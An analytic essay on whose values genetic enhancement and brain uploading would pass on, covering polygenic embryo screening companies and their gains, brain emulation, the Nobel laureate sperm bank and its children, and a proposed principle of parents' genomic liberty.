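# Whose Values Are Carried Forward by Genetic Enhancement and by Uploading

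## Two ways to make smarter humans, and what it means to carry values forward

Genetic enhancement and uploading are two proposed ways of making human minds more capable. Genetic enhancement means selecting or editing a future child's genome to raise abilities such as intelligence, and clinics already sell a weak form of it. Uploading, which nobody has done even for a mouse, means scanning a person's brain and running it as software. The resulting emulation, called an upload, should think and choose as that person would.

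Some of the interest in genetic enhancement and uploading comes from people worried about AI. They argue that if the world needs smarter minds than it has, it would be better for those minds to be human, because humans already have human values. But humans disagree about religion, family, freedom, animals and much else, so any plan to pass on "human values" would pass on the values of particular people.

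### From IVF to engineered genomes

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb. A couple often ends up with several embryos. Embryo selection means testing them and implanting one chosen partly for its genome. For a disease caused by a single faulty gene, the laboratory looks for that fault. But thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on intelligence, and a polygenic score adds up these effects to predict it.

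Companies have sold polygenic tests of embryos since 2019, as D'Agostino recounts in *Optimized Offspring* (2026). One of them, Nucleus Genomics, illustrates its service with a sample report that lists "IQ: +2 points" for a couple's likely children. The ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that this screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet.

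Two points is not much, and some arithmetic shows why choosing among a handful of embryos will not yield a genius. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, assumes that a polygenic score correlates with IQ at 0.4. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so each standard deviation gained on the score should bring about 0.4 × 15 = 6 points of IQ. He reserves the word "strong" for methods that could add 30 points or more. That takes five standard deviations, a score that about one person in 3.5 million has by luck, and no couple has 3.5 million embryos. (He also says that he has not evaluated the research behind the 0.4. If part of the correlation is not causal, the gains shrink in proportion.)

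The stronger methods build the rare genome rather than relying on chance to produce it. In iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman first described in 2009, technicians would take stem cells from the best-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. This would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. The main obstacle, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

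Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from the best whole chromosomes available. Some of the necessary techniques already exist. *High-fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination* (2025) reports moving human chromosomes into mouse stem cells and back into human cells, then removing the chromosomes they were replacing. The aim was to build synthetic chromosomes, and the work produced no babies.

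The other family of methods, editing, changes the DNA in place. A strong version would need a great many changes over repeated rounds. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported editing early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments. Dieter Egli, who led the work, told D'Agostino's readers that the technique is not ready for reproductive use.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the real bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. A cell can carry the desired genome and still fail to grow into a healthy baby if those marks are wrong, and nobody yet knows how to set them reliably in an engineered cell. He is an advocate and, by his own account, not a biologist, and his estimates of how strong each method is come from simulations of a simplified model. I would trust them more for ranking the methods than for forecasting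 a child's IQ.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

In computing, emulation means that one computer behaves exactly like another despite having different hardware. In *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, Liu and Writer apply this idea to brains by extracting the brain's information, converting it into a program, and running the program.

Extracting the information needed to upload a brain either kills the patient or is done after death. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first record activity in a living brain. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the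 connections between them. The resulting wiring map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect, but it is not enough to determine how each one behaves, so modellers have to supply the rules using recordings and molecular data. They then run the model with a simulated or robotic body so that it can receive sensory input and act.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary, may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation reproduces the causes of the person's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, so it would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters a good deal for values because a simulation could repeat a person's stated principles and still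 depart badly from that person's values on the first moral question they never wrote about.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers how much detail an emulation needs by separating fast processes in the brain from slow ones. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but they know far less about how neurons and synapses change over hours and days, which is what learning consists of. A "frozen" emulation, which leaves out these slow changes, might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. According to the memo, an emulation that got them slightly wrong would probably resemble a long-term drug user, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, emotions and personality.

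It is easy to accept that a belief is whatever plays a belief's part in thinking, so that the right wiring would be enough to recreate it. *Everything and More*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, raises a deeper doubt by arguing that this is much less obvious for feelings and motives. If that is right, a copy made from wiring alone could keep what a person knew and lose what the person cared about.

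An upload is data, so whoever holds it can keep a saved state, a copy from one moment, and restart the upload from there any number of times.

### Why humans first, and how long it would take

The case for enhancing humans first starts from the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that has the goals its makers intended. If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to a book that argues for halting superhuman AI, says the problem is solvable but too hard for present researchers. It suggests that people one or two steps above Einstein might solve it, and that they would come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. A companion page, If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have at least some chance of telling who is kind.

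*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt, 2025) offers a shorter argument. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity stupider would lower the risk of catastrophe, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest one. So more intelligence would probably help. This argument leaves open who gets the extra intelligence and what they want.

The corresponding hope for uploading is that a faithful copy of a person has human values by construction. The memo mostly rejects this hope because of cost and timing, and because a person in such strange circumstances might not stay trustworthy.

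Timing is a problem for both routes. A child conceived in 2027 would start a research career around 2050, and the strong genetic methods will not exist in 2027. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, with an error of 20 to 50 years. The memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Given what AI models can already do in late 2026 and how quickly they are improving, neither route can succeed before human-level AI arrives unless governments stop AI development for decades or progress falls well below its present pace.

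Advocates mostly concede this. If Anyone Builds It states that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development and that the AI companies must shut down first. According to tsvibt, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the book's two authors, proposes enhancement as a way out for a world where AI has already been delayed but the delay is unstable. The memo describes uploads as useful only under a global moratorium.

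### Values, and three questions about them

Values here are the things a person cares about for their own sake and the moral and political commitments that guide the person's choices. They are distinct from abilities. For example, someone can be skilled at argument without caring whether the conclusion is true.

People who ask whether a technology would "preserve human values" may be asking whether it copies values accurately, so that the new mind wants what the old one wanted; how representative the values carried forward are, meaning how closely they match the spread of values among all living people; or whether those values are good. Values can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A flawless upload of a torturer would be accurate, but the values it preserved would be bad. Similarly, a fair sample of humanity in 1700 would have been representative, even though a great many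 of its members would have accepted slavery.

The word "pre-aligned" blurs the difference between sharing basic human motives and being good. *If Anyone Builds It* expects enhanced people to share those motives, but it also calls for them to start out "visibly altruistic and charitable", and selecting people for those traits makes the group less representative of humanity. Uploading involves a trade-off between representativeness and lives. According to the memo, one emulation will not represent human values if they vary widely. The remedy is to scan more people, but scanning kills each person.

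Value drift is change in what a person, lineage or society values that it would not have endorsed beforehand. For example, a man's values drift if a scanning error changes his loyalties. Giving up meat after hearing arguments one was always willing to weigh does not count as drift. Drift can be an improvement, since a slaveholding society would hardly have endorsed its descendants' opposition to slavery. A society's values change partly through cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones with other values take their place.

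For counting sources there is a simple formula. If person *i* supplies a share *pᵢ* of a population's values, the effective number of sources is

1 / (*p₁*² + *p₂*² + *p₃*² + …)

Ten people with equal shares of influence give a number of 10. If one of them supplies 91 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the number falls to about 1.2. It measures only how concentrated influence is, so a thousand equally influential people from one profession in one city count as a thousand sources, however alike they are.

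### Four questions for every case

Sperm banks, clinics and uploading plans differ in so many ways that it helps to ask the same things of each.

- Whose genome or brain is the source? A child normally has two genetic parents, though chromosome selection could draw on many donors for a single child. An upload has one source.
- Who does the choosing? Parents pick the embryo, but a company has built the score and decided which traits to show them. With uploading, the choice lies with the volunteer and with whoever owns or pays for the scanner.
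- What is transmitted? A genome carries dispositions, tendencies of temperament and ability that a life can take in many directions. A scan would carry a whole adult mind, down to its grudges and its politics. Heritability often causes confusion here. It is the share of the differences in a trait, within a given population, that goes with genetic differences, and it cannot tell anyone how much of one person's outlook "comes from" genes.
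- What happens afterwards? A child has an upbringing, then friends, teachers and a country. An upload may learn, or its owner may copy it, alter it or restart it. In both cases it matters how much influence the new minds get.

### The contrast under test

The common view favours enhancement, and a serious argument supports it. Millions of couples, in every culture, would have children from their own genomes. They could select for intelligence without agreeing on any moral question, and no committee would have to decide whose values are correct. The children would inherit dispositions but not doctrines. They would grow up among other people, argue with their parents, and be free to reject what they were taught, perhaps with better arguments than their parents had, as would each generation after them.

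Uploading looks like the reverse on every count. Scanning destroys the brain, so few will volunteer, and those few will be unusual. Each upload begins as an adult with the convictions that person held when scanned, and a saved state can restore that person unchanged a century later. If Anyone Builds It repeats the old saying that science advances "one funeral at a time", but uploads need not die, so younger generations need not replace them. A civilisation that relied on uploads for its thinking might keep applying the opinions of a handful of people long after everyone else would have abandoned them.

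This contrast rests on two assumptions. The first is that enhancement will be widely used. At the prices D'Agostino gives, a couple with six embryos would pay about $30,000 for one round of IVF and screening. Polygenic scores also work less well outside the ancestry groups that supplied most of the data, and Benson-Tilsen says only more data can close that gap. Some advocates also have in mind a small team of exceptional researchers rather than a whole generation.

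The other assumption, that uploads do not change, holds only for a frozen emulation, which would lose coherence within minutes and so could not do research or govern anything. An upload capable of years of work would have to learn, as the original person did. Whether its values would change along with its knowledge, and whether its owners would let them, depends on how it is built and run.

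## The sperm bank that sought Nobel laureates

In 1980 a businessman in California opened a sperm bank to spread the genes of men he admired, and it ran until 1999. It was a very weak form of genetic enhancement because it didn't edit genomes or score embryos. But it is one of the few real attempts by a small group of people to decide whose genes a new generation should carry, and the children are now adults, so we can ask whose values they ended up with.

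### Muller's two lists

The idea came from Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for founding the study of how radiation changes genes. He despised the American eugenics movement. Carlson (2009), in *Hermann Joseph Muller*, describes a paper of 1932 in which Muller attacked the movement for treating poverty and crime as inborn. He argued that eugenics could succeed only in a socialist country, where children of every class and colour had equal chances. He then went to work in the Soviet Union, finished a book called *Out of the Night* in the mid-1930s, and sent a translation to Stalin with a long letter in favour of a breeding programme. (The journalist David Plotz later wrote in Slate that Muller tried to recruit Stalin as a donor. In Carlson's account he only wanted Stalin's backing.)

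The book proposed mass artificial insemination, in which one exceptional man would father children by thousands of women. Faherty writes in *The quest to breed gifted children* that the aim was to give future populations the "innate quality" of men like Newton, Leonardo, Beethoven and Marx. A reviewer in The Spectator (1936) thought this could happen, and said that thousands of Russian women would have been proud to bear Lenin's child.

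In 1959 Muller gave a different list of names, which left out Marx and added Lincoln. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, quotes a Chicago lecture in which he wished for more people of the calibre of Einstein, Pasteur, Descartes, Leonardo or Lincoln. Between the two lists, Stalin had read Muller's book and rejected it, the Soviet state had executed two geneticists who once worked in Muller's Texas laboratory, and his friend Nikolai Vavilov had starved in a Soviet prison. According to Indiana University Libraries' *Hermann J. Muller*, his experiences in the Soviet Union ended his communist sympathies, though he stayed on the left.

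The two lists are limited evidence. The four names Faherty gives may not be the whole first list, and the second list illustrated a passage about cloning. Muller had also had to testify before the House Un-American Activities Committee, so he had good reason to leave Marx out whatever he privately thought of him. But politics is the most likely reason for the change, whether Muller had changed his mind or was being careful, since Marx was no less able in 1959 than in 1936. A child conceived because of the first list would have been in her early twenties when Muller published the second.

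Muller also changed his mind about who should choose, or at least became clearer about it. Carlson says that when Muller revived the scheme in 1957 as "germinal choice", he wanted users to choose the sperm or eggs. Time's *Medicine* column described a catalogue from which parents would pick "personifications of their own ideals", though somebody would still have to compile it. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, recounts a London conference at which Muller proposed a list of eugenically fit men for couples "idealistic enough" to use it. At the same meeting Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, mused about a government that sterilised everyone through the food supply and then licensed some people to have children. Under Muller's proposal, couples would have been free to ignore the list, but according to Brandt, critics at the time still wanted to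 know who would have the authority to decide.

### Who gave the sperm and who used it

Robert Graham, who made his fortune from shatterproof plastic spectacle lenses, borrowed Muller's idea but justified it with the opposite politics. In a 1971 book, which Plotz summarised in Slate, Graham argued that welfare programmes let "retrograde humans" outbreed the intelligent, which would lead to communism. Carlson reports that Muller, in failing health, refused to endorse a sperm bank planned in California because it rested on the values of the old eugenics. Graham nevertheless originally named his bank after Muller, who had died in 1967.

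Most of what is known about the Repository for Germinal Choice comes from Plotz, who investigated it for Slate in 2001 and then wrote *The Genius Factory* (2005). He found that much of the legend was false, including a few claims he had published two weeks earlier.

No child was born from a Nobel laureate's sperm through Graham's bank, although legend held that the bank was full of it. Graham approached the two dozen or more laureates living in California, and Plotz's best account is that three agreed, though other counts run from two to five. When Graham announced the bank in early 1980, the publicity was so bad that two of the three left at once. The third, William Shockley, an inventor of the transistor who was by then notorious for his views on race, never donated again.

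Paul Smith, the bank's first director, told Slate that he then looked for future laureates, mostly among young scientists at Berkeley and the California Institute of Technology. In four years he approached about 100 men, and between six and ten became donors. The bank did not pay them. All its donors were white, and Smith said those who signed up tended to share Graham's worry that human intelligence was declining. When Smith left in 1984, he took the donors with him. Graham began again with letters to promising scientists and introductions at conferences, and later added athletes, artists and businessmen.

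Graham set no intellectual test for the women, although the press reported that they had to belong to Mensa, the high-IQ society. He did promote the bank in a Mensa magazine. Hundreds of women applied in the first few years, and Smith remembered turning down two, one because she took lithium and the other because she was obese and diabetic. The bank excluded single women and lesbians at the insistence of Graham's wife. Almost all the applicants had infertile husbands and saw the bank as the best of some bad options.

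Plotz gave three different figures for the number of children. He reported 229, the bank's own claim, in February 2001, then 219 that May, and 215 in a radio interview, WFAE's *Telling the Full Story of 'The Genius Factory'* (2005). The last figure is probably the best, since it followed the most research, but nobody can check it because no one connected with the bank will say what became of its records. Graham, who had paid for everything himself, died in 1997, aged 90. His family did not share his enthusiasm and closed the bank in early 1999, and the staff destroyed the remaining sperm.

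### What became of the children

In May 2001 Plotz described 15 of the children in Slate, aged 6 to 19 and from nine families. Parents of about six reported perfect grades. One girl was an outstanding singer, one boy was studying quantum theory, and another boy had a developmental disability and could not speak. By 2005 Plotz had been in touch with about 30 of the 215 children. He told WFAE that they were above-average students as a group, though some were below average and some had serious health problems.

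This evidence is very weak. Plotz had communicated directly with only three of the 15, all teenage boys, and had heard about the rest from their parents. Parents who are delighted with their children are also the most likely to answer a reporter's appeal. Nobody tested the children or compared them with children of ordinary donors raised in similar homes. Seven of the 15 had the same genetic father, an Olympic gold medallist listed as Donor Fuchsia. Of the other seven donors, one had two children in the group and six had one each, so the effective number of genetic fathers was 225 / (49 + 4 + 6), or about 3.8.

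Plotz called his material "anecdote, not data", but he did not always treat it that way. In 2001 he thought that genes and devoted parents had probably both helped. By 2005 he was telling interviewers that women this determined would have raised accomplished children with anybody's sperm. That may well be true, but we can't tell from 30 volunteers and no comparison group whether to credit the donors or the mothers. The obvious comparison would be with the many women who applied to the bank and then had children some other way, but the list of their names has disappeared with everything else.

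Most of this concerns grades and talents. On what the children cared about, there are only a few boys to go on.

The best known of the bank's children is Doron Blake, the second to be born, whom Plotz profiled at 18 in Slate's *The Nobel Sperm Bank Celebrity*. His mother Afton, an unmarried psychologist whom Plotz calls a hippie, somehow got past the rule against single women. She tried a laureate's sperm without success, then chose Donor Red, a science professor who had won prizes for playing classical music. By Doron's own vague account, he scored about 180 on an IQ test at six, though he got bored and did not finish it. Graham was thrilled with him, sent him books and took the family out to dinner.

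Graham valued reason and hard science, and hoped for children who would change the world. At 18, Doron was studying comparative religion, described his beliefs as a mixture of Wicca, Taoism and Buddhism, and wanted to teach at his old school. "I don't think you can breed for good people," he told Plotz. He attributed his character to how his mother had raised him.

He may be right, but his case cannot show it, because Afton Blake gave him half his genes as well as his whole upbringing. If he turned out like her, either could be the reason. The case is better evidence about Graham, who got the clever boy he had hoped for and knew him for years, but did not make him a follower.

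Another boy, "Gage", seems at first to be a counterexample. At 14 he was trading stocks, shared his donor's interest in economics, and had rebelled against his very liberal parents, partly by trying to stop his mother smoking marijuana. He might have inherited the donor's temperament, but a teenager with very liberal parents might also become more conservative simply by rebelling.

The oddest story is that of "Tom", who, judging by the details, is the boy Slate called "Jon". At 15 he was planning to go to professional wrestling school. His mother overheard, told him that he came from the Nobel sperm bank, and said his genes meant he was better than that. He began to take school a little more seriously and decided that his father might be Jonas Salk, the inventor of the polio vaccine. He also read up on Graham and concluded that he "was pretty much a Nazi". After a two-year search, he and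 Plotz traced his father, Donor Coral, to a filthy house in Florida with a single working light bulb. Coral was a doctor with a dubious past who had never won a Nobel Prize. Plotz told The Harvard Crimson's *Shopping for Sperm* that the cleverest teenager he ever met also came from Coral's sperm. The bank did affect Tom's ambitions, but through a false story his mother told him.

### Setting the menu and choosing from it

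Graham decided which men went into the catalogue. The women chose among them for their own reasons and brought up the children, and he had little say in how they did it. The parents had agreed to answer surveys, but most ignored the one he posted in the early 1990s. His beliefs could reach a child only if he or the parents taught them, or if the donor's genes carried something of them. He met many of the children, and one mother even thought of him as her children's real father, but there is no sign that he won anyone over to his beliefs.

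Graham had founded the bank to preserve the genes of scientists, but the women who used it mostly had other reasons. Four of the first six mothers Plotz spoke to worked in medicine, and they wanted a healthy family history as much as intelligence. Others asked whether the donor was tall, good-looking or athletic. Smith had at first recruited for intelligence alone, but this didn't satisfy his clients, so he began recruiting for other traits too. Three of the nine families in Plotz's 2001 group chose Donor Fuchsia, a handsome athlete and businessman.

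Still, deciding which donors to offer arguably gave Graham enough control. A woman who wanted a black donor could not have one. Some of the men who turned Smith down took him for a Nazi, while those who agreed tended to sympathise with eugenics, so the recruiting filtered donors by outlook as well as by ability. Women could not see this in the catalogue, which listed the donors' hobbies and eye colour but not their views on the welfare state. If genes have any influence on such views, every woman who used the bank was selecting for Graham's, whichever donor she picked.

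Animal breeders have a formula for the size of this effect. If only the fathers come from a selected group, the expected shift in the children is

½ × *h*² × *S*

where *S* is how far the fathers' average lies from the population's, and *h*² is the heritability of the trait, counting only genetic effects that add up. Suppose the donors stood one standard deviation above average in sympathy for eugenics, and suppose the heritability were 0.4. (Both numbers are invented for illustration, and family studies are the place to look for real ones.) The children would shift by ½ × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 standard deviations. About 58 per cent of them would then be more sympathetic than the average person, instead of 50 per cent. That is a real influence, and the mothers could not have removed it by choosing carefully. But it is a nudge, it leaves out everything the children would learn at home, and it applied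 to some 215 people.

Graham's selection of donors would matter much more if everybody had to use his bank, but he never had that power. Econlib (2010) quotes Plotz's finding that many of the mothers went to Graham because they thought no other bank gave them a real choice of donor. They were not quite right, since The New Atlantis describes The Sperm Bank of California as another early bank that let patients choose from a catalogue. The large commercial banks soon followed, with dozens of pages on each donor, and a woman who disliked Graham's selection could go to any of them. But more catalogues help only if they differ. If every bank left out the same kinds of men because their sperm sold badly, women would have had hardly any more choice. The same could happen with the companies that now sell embryo scores.

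## Embryo screening for intelligence and the parents who choose it

Women who used Robert Graham's sperm bank had children with a stranger's genes, whereas couples who buy embryo screening choose among their own embryos. The screening company only ranks the embryos. But it ranks every couple's embryos in much the same way, and several companies now rank them by intelligence.

### The companies and their customers

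NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that Herasight, an American company, screens embryos for disease risks, height, longevity and IQ. Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* says the company charges up to $50,000. A health-only version costs about $20,000, so couples with less to spend do not see the IQ predictions.

Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo service in June 2025. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a package that screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence. The Independent's *Silicon Valley executives are spending up to $50,000 to screen embryos* reports that Nucleus and Herasight charge roughly $6,000 to $50,000 for IQ prediction.

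Orchid, a third company, sequences an embryo's whole genome and gives risk scores for illnesses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Critics have accused it of also screening for intelligence. Fabo (2026) writes in *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* that Orchid denies this, while Heliospect Genomics, another rival, openly offers intelligence screening. The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* gives Orchid's price as $2,500 per embryo, on top of about $20,000 for a cycle of IVF. A couple with ten embryos would pay about $45,000, and more if they needed several cycles to get ten.

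The companies do not seem to publish how many couples have chosen an embryo by its IQ score. The closest figure comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which reported that Genomic Prediction, the laboratory that handles embryo biopsies for Nucleus, had screened 120,000 embryos by the time Nucleus launched its service. That figure covers every kind of genetic test. Even if all 120,000 embryos had become children chosen for intelligence, they would equal less than one in a thousand of the babies born worldwide in a single year.

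No one has published a proper survey of the customers' incomes or ancestry, so the evidence on who they are comes from prices and press reports. The Independent writes about technology executives. The Washington Post describes the social circle of Orchid's founder, in Silicon Valley and other technology hubs, as an ideal market. Nucleus wants a wider market and advertises on the New York subway to show that its product is for everyone, but customers still have to be able to afford IVF.

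The law further limits which parents can screen their embryos. According to Al Majalla, Britain and many other places prohibit screening for polygenic conditions such as high blood pressure, let alone height. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* reports that Australian companies do not offer the tests. A British or Australian couple could presumably go to an American clinic, which makes wealth matter even more.

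In the United States, most of the resistance has come from organizations that cannot ban the practice. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers choosing embryos for intelligence or height outside the scope of reproductive medicine. On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. The division's main finding, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, was that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

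### Who would use it if they could

Present customers may not be representative of the people who would want the service if it were cheap and legal. In an earlier American survey, summarised in Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, nearly three-quarters of adults supported screening embryos for health conditions, but only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease.

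The best recent survey, *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026), complicates that picture. The researchers suspected that people might not ask for genetic information but still use it if they had it. They divided 1,467 American adults into one group that said whether they would test their embryos for each of four things, and another that received the genetic information and chose between pairs of embryos. The results come from the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*.

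| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of picking an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were more hesitant to ask about IQ or antisocial behaviour than about heart disease. But when they had the information, they avoided low IQ and antisocial behaviour much more than poor eyesight, which is a medical condition. A sample of 623 Chinese adults showed the same pattern with slightly larger gaps.

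The respondents were judging imaginary embryos and had been told to suppose that they were already having fertility treatment. The questions presented every prediction in the same simple format, which made predictions of behaviour look much more reliable than they are. They also asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier surveys had asked about seeking high IQ. Awad and colleagues think this change in wording may explain much of the apparent rise in support.

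Still, more than half of the Americans would have tested for antisocial behaviour, and how a person treats others is much closer to values than IQ is. So the wish to influence a child's character extends beyond a few technologists in California.

The present customers are far from "broadly human" because most people who might want the service cannot afford it, do not need IVF or live where it is illegal. But it is easy to exaggerate how much this matters, because most of these couples would have had children anyway, with the same pool of genes and the same upbringing. Choosing one embryo over another does not add to the number of wealthy Americans in the next generation.

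The effective number of sources may be too reassuring here. If 10,000 unrelated couples each have one screened child, the effective number is 20,000, compared with about 3.8 for the fathers of the children Plotz described. But nearly all of those 20,000 parents might be well-off professionals.

### What choosing among ten embryos achieves

How much influence screened children might gain depends partly on how much cleverer they would be. For a couple with *n* embryos, the expected gain over choosing one at random is

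*E(n)* × √(*R*² / 2) × 15

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and the 15 converts the result into IQ points. *E(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, or how far above average the best of *n* embryos should score. It is 1.54 for ten embryos.

The division by two is there because embryos of one couple are siblings, and siblings differ less than strangers do. Suppose the score varies across the population with variance *V*, and couples pair up without regard to it. The average of two parents' scores then has variance *V*/2. But their children's generation has variance *V* again, so the other half must come from the shuffling of genes that makes siblings differ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which is sceptical of the industry, builds its model from the same two halves.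 A couple can select only on the half that lies between their own embryos. (If people tend to marry partners with similar scores, it is somewhat less than half.)

With ten embryos and a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × √0.06 × 15, or about 5.7 points. In September 2026 Nucleus presented a model that uses about seven million genetic variants. In a test on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, it explained about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability within families. That raises the gain to 1.54 × √0.095 × 15, or about 7.1 points.

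| Embryos | *E(n)* | Gain if the score explains 12% | Gain if it explains 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

Nucleus gives a figure of 7.2 points for ten embryos, almost exactly what the simple formula gives. The company also advertises a difference of 14.3 points, but Radar Digital points out that this is the gap between the best and worst of the ten. Without screening, a couple would not deliberately choose the worst embryo.

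Much of the gap between 12 and 19 per cent may come from how one accounts for noise in the test. UK Biobank, the British research database behind most of these scores, measured reasoning with 13 questions that people answered in a few minutes. Someone who takes such a test twice gets different results, and a genome can't predict the part due to luck. One commercial score explained about 13 per cent of the differences on this test within families. After a correction for the noise, it explained about 21 per cent of the differences in underlying ability. The correction is reasonable because parents care about ability rather than a single test result, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. The company has also kept the details of how it builds the score secret, so outsiders cannot fully check the claim.

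Seven points is an average over many families, and a particular couple might gain much less. The following figures assume that half of all variation in IQ lies between siblings, which is about right. Given two embryos, a score that explains 19 per cent of the variation would pick the cleverer one about 64 per cent of the time. With ten embryos, roughly one chosen child in four would still fall below the average expected for that couple's children. If the top embryo fails to implant and the couple uses the second, the expected gain drops from 7.1 points to 4.6. The advertising body's objection seems fair to me, because a tendency across thousands of families doesn't show which embryo will be the cleverest.

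The gain also depends on ancestry. In a sample of American children, the commercial score whose formula is secret kept 89 per cent of its strength among Hispanic children, 66 per cent among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asians, though the last figure comes from only 136 children. If Nucleus's score weakened in the same way, an African American couple with ten embryos would gain about 4.7 points for the same fee, and an East Asian couple about 4.2.

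An average gain of seven points across a whole population, from 100 to 107, would raise the share of people with an IQ above 130 from about 2 per cent to about 6. So if screening stayed expensive for a generation, the children of people who could pay for it would be somewhat more common among scientists and officials than they already are. This would give those families' values more influence, though private schools probably have a larger effect.

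Selecting embryos for intelligence should hardly change the children's values. In comparisons between siblings, scoring one standard deviation higher on the genetic score for intelligence, whose formula is secret, went with only 0.05 standard deviations less neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and low mood. A couple who chose only on intelligence would get a child with nearly the same temperament as one born without selection, though this would be different if they could choose temperament too.

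### What parents may choose

In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that the laws governing such choices should recognize parents' right to choose their children's genomes freely. He means a right against the state and compares it to freedom of speech. People can defend someone's right to say something they find vile, and the principle likewise does not imply that any particular choice is good. He says that he knows next to nothing about law and expects to change his mind.

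The state could still forbid six kinds of choice without breaching the principle:

- choices that are clearly very unsafe, such as a genome meant to produce a man ten feet tall;
- removing a core part of human nature, for which his examples include guilt, love, curiosity and moral conscience;
- extreme harm to other citizens, as with a child so disagreeable and so lacking in conscientiousness that psychopathy would be likely;
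- using somebody's DNA without consent, for example to clone them;
- choices by parents with such severe mental impairment that they cannot judge what traits to give a child;
- "permanent silencing", which means leaving a child unable to communicate its state of mind. Obedience could do this if it were so extreme that the child literally could not say anything it had not been told to say.

Many choices remain legal. Parents may clone themselves, and a blind couple may choose to have a blind child. A couple who want an artist may choose a child more disagreeable than 39 people in 40, even if the parents are wrong about what makes an artist.

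Benson-Tilsen gives stronger protection to five of parents' freedoms. Parents may decline to intervene, pass on their own genes and traits, or move a child towards the average. They may also make well-informed choices that a reasonable person would see as aimed at the child's wellbeing or at other people's.

The exception for silencing is the most important of the six because his scheme depends on the children's testimony. He expects mistakes, and expects the children to grow up and complain about them. If many people with some trait say they would much rather not have had it, later parents, clinics and perhaps governments can respond, but this works only if the children are able to complain.

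Two of his freedoms, to leave a child's genome alone and to pass on one's own traits, would also be hard to oppose, even for someone who dislikes the rest. Under them, a religious couple who think it wrong to discard embryos would never have to use the technology, and nobody could make a deaf couple "correct" their child. Governments have sterilised people for their genes, so a rule that keeps the state out has obvious attractions. It should also preserve more variety in values than any official list of desirable traits.

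But Benson-Tilsen had earlier described a danger that the principle does little to prevent. *Downside risks of genomic selection*, which he wrote in 2022 as tsvibt, lists as fully as he could what might go wrong. One risk is selection for values. Many political attitudes and personality traits seem to have substantial genetic components (family studies can examine how substantial), so parents or governments might select children to hold certain attitudes. He wrote that in many cases this would shift the centre of humanity's values in a "seemingly non-epistemic way", and that it would take away some of the children's agency.

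"Non-epistemic" means that the change would not come from anyone learning anything. Arguments and experience played at least some part in people giving up slavery. By contrast, if the next generation cared more about obedience because clinics had sold parents embryo scores for it, nobody would have learned anything about whether obedience is good. The change could still be for the better, but only by luck or because the parents happened to be right.

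He added that some entries on the list are unlikely or fixable and that the benefits may well outweigh them. Values also shift without reasons all the time. If devout families have more children than secular ones, the next generation may be more devout even though no argument has persuaded anyone. So the warning must be that a new and deliberate cause of such shifts deserves some suspicion, not that all such shifts are intolerable.

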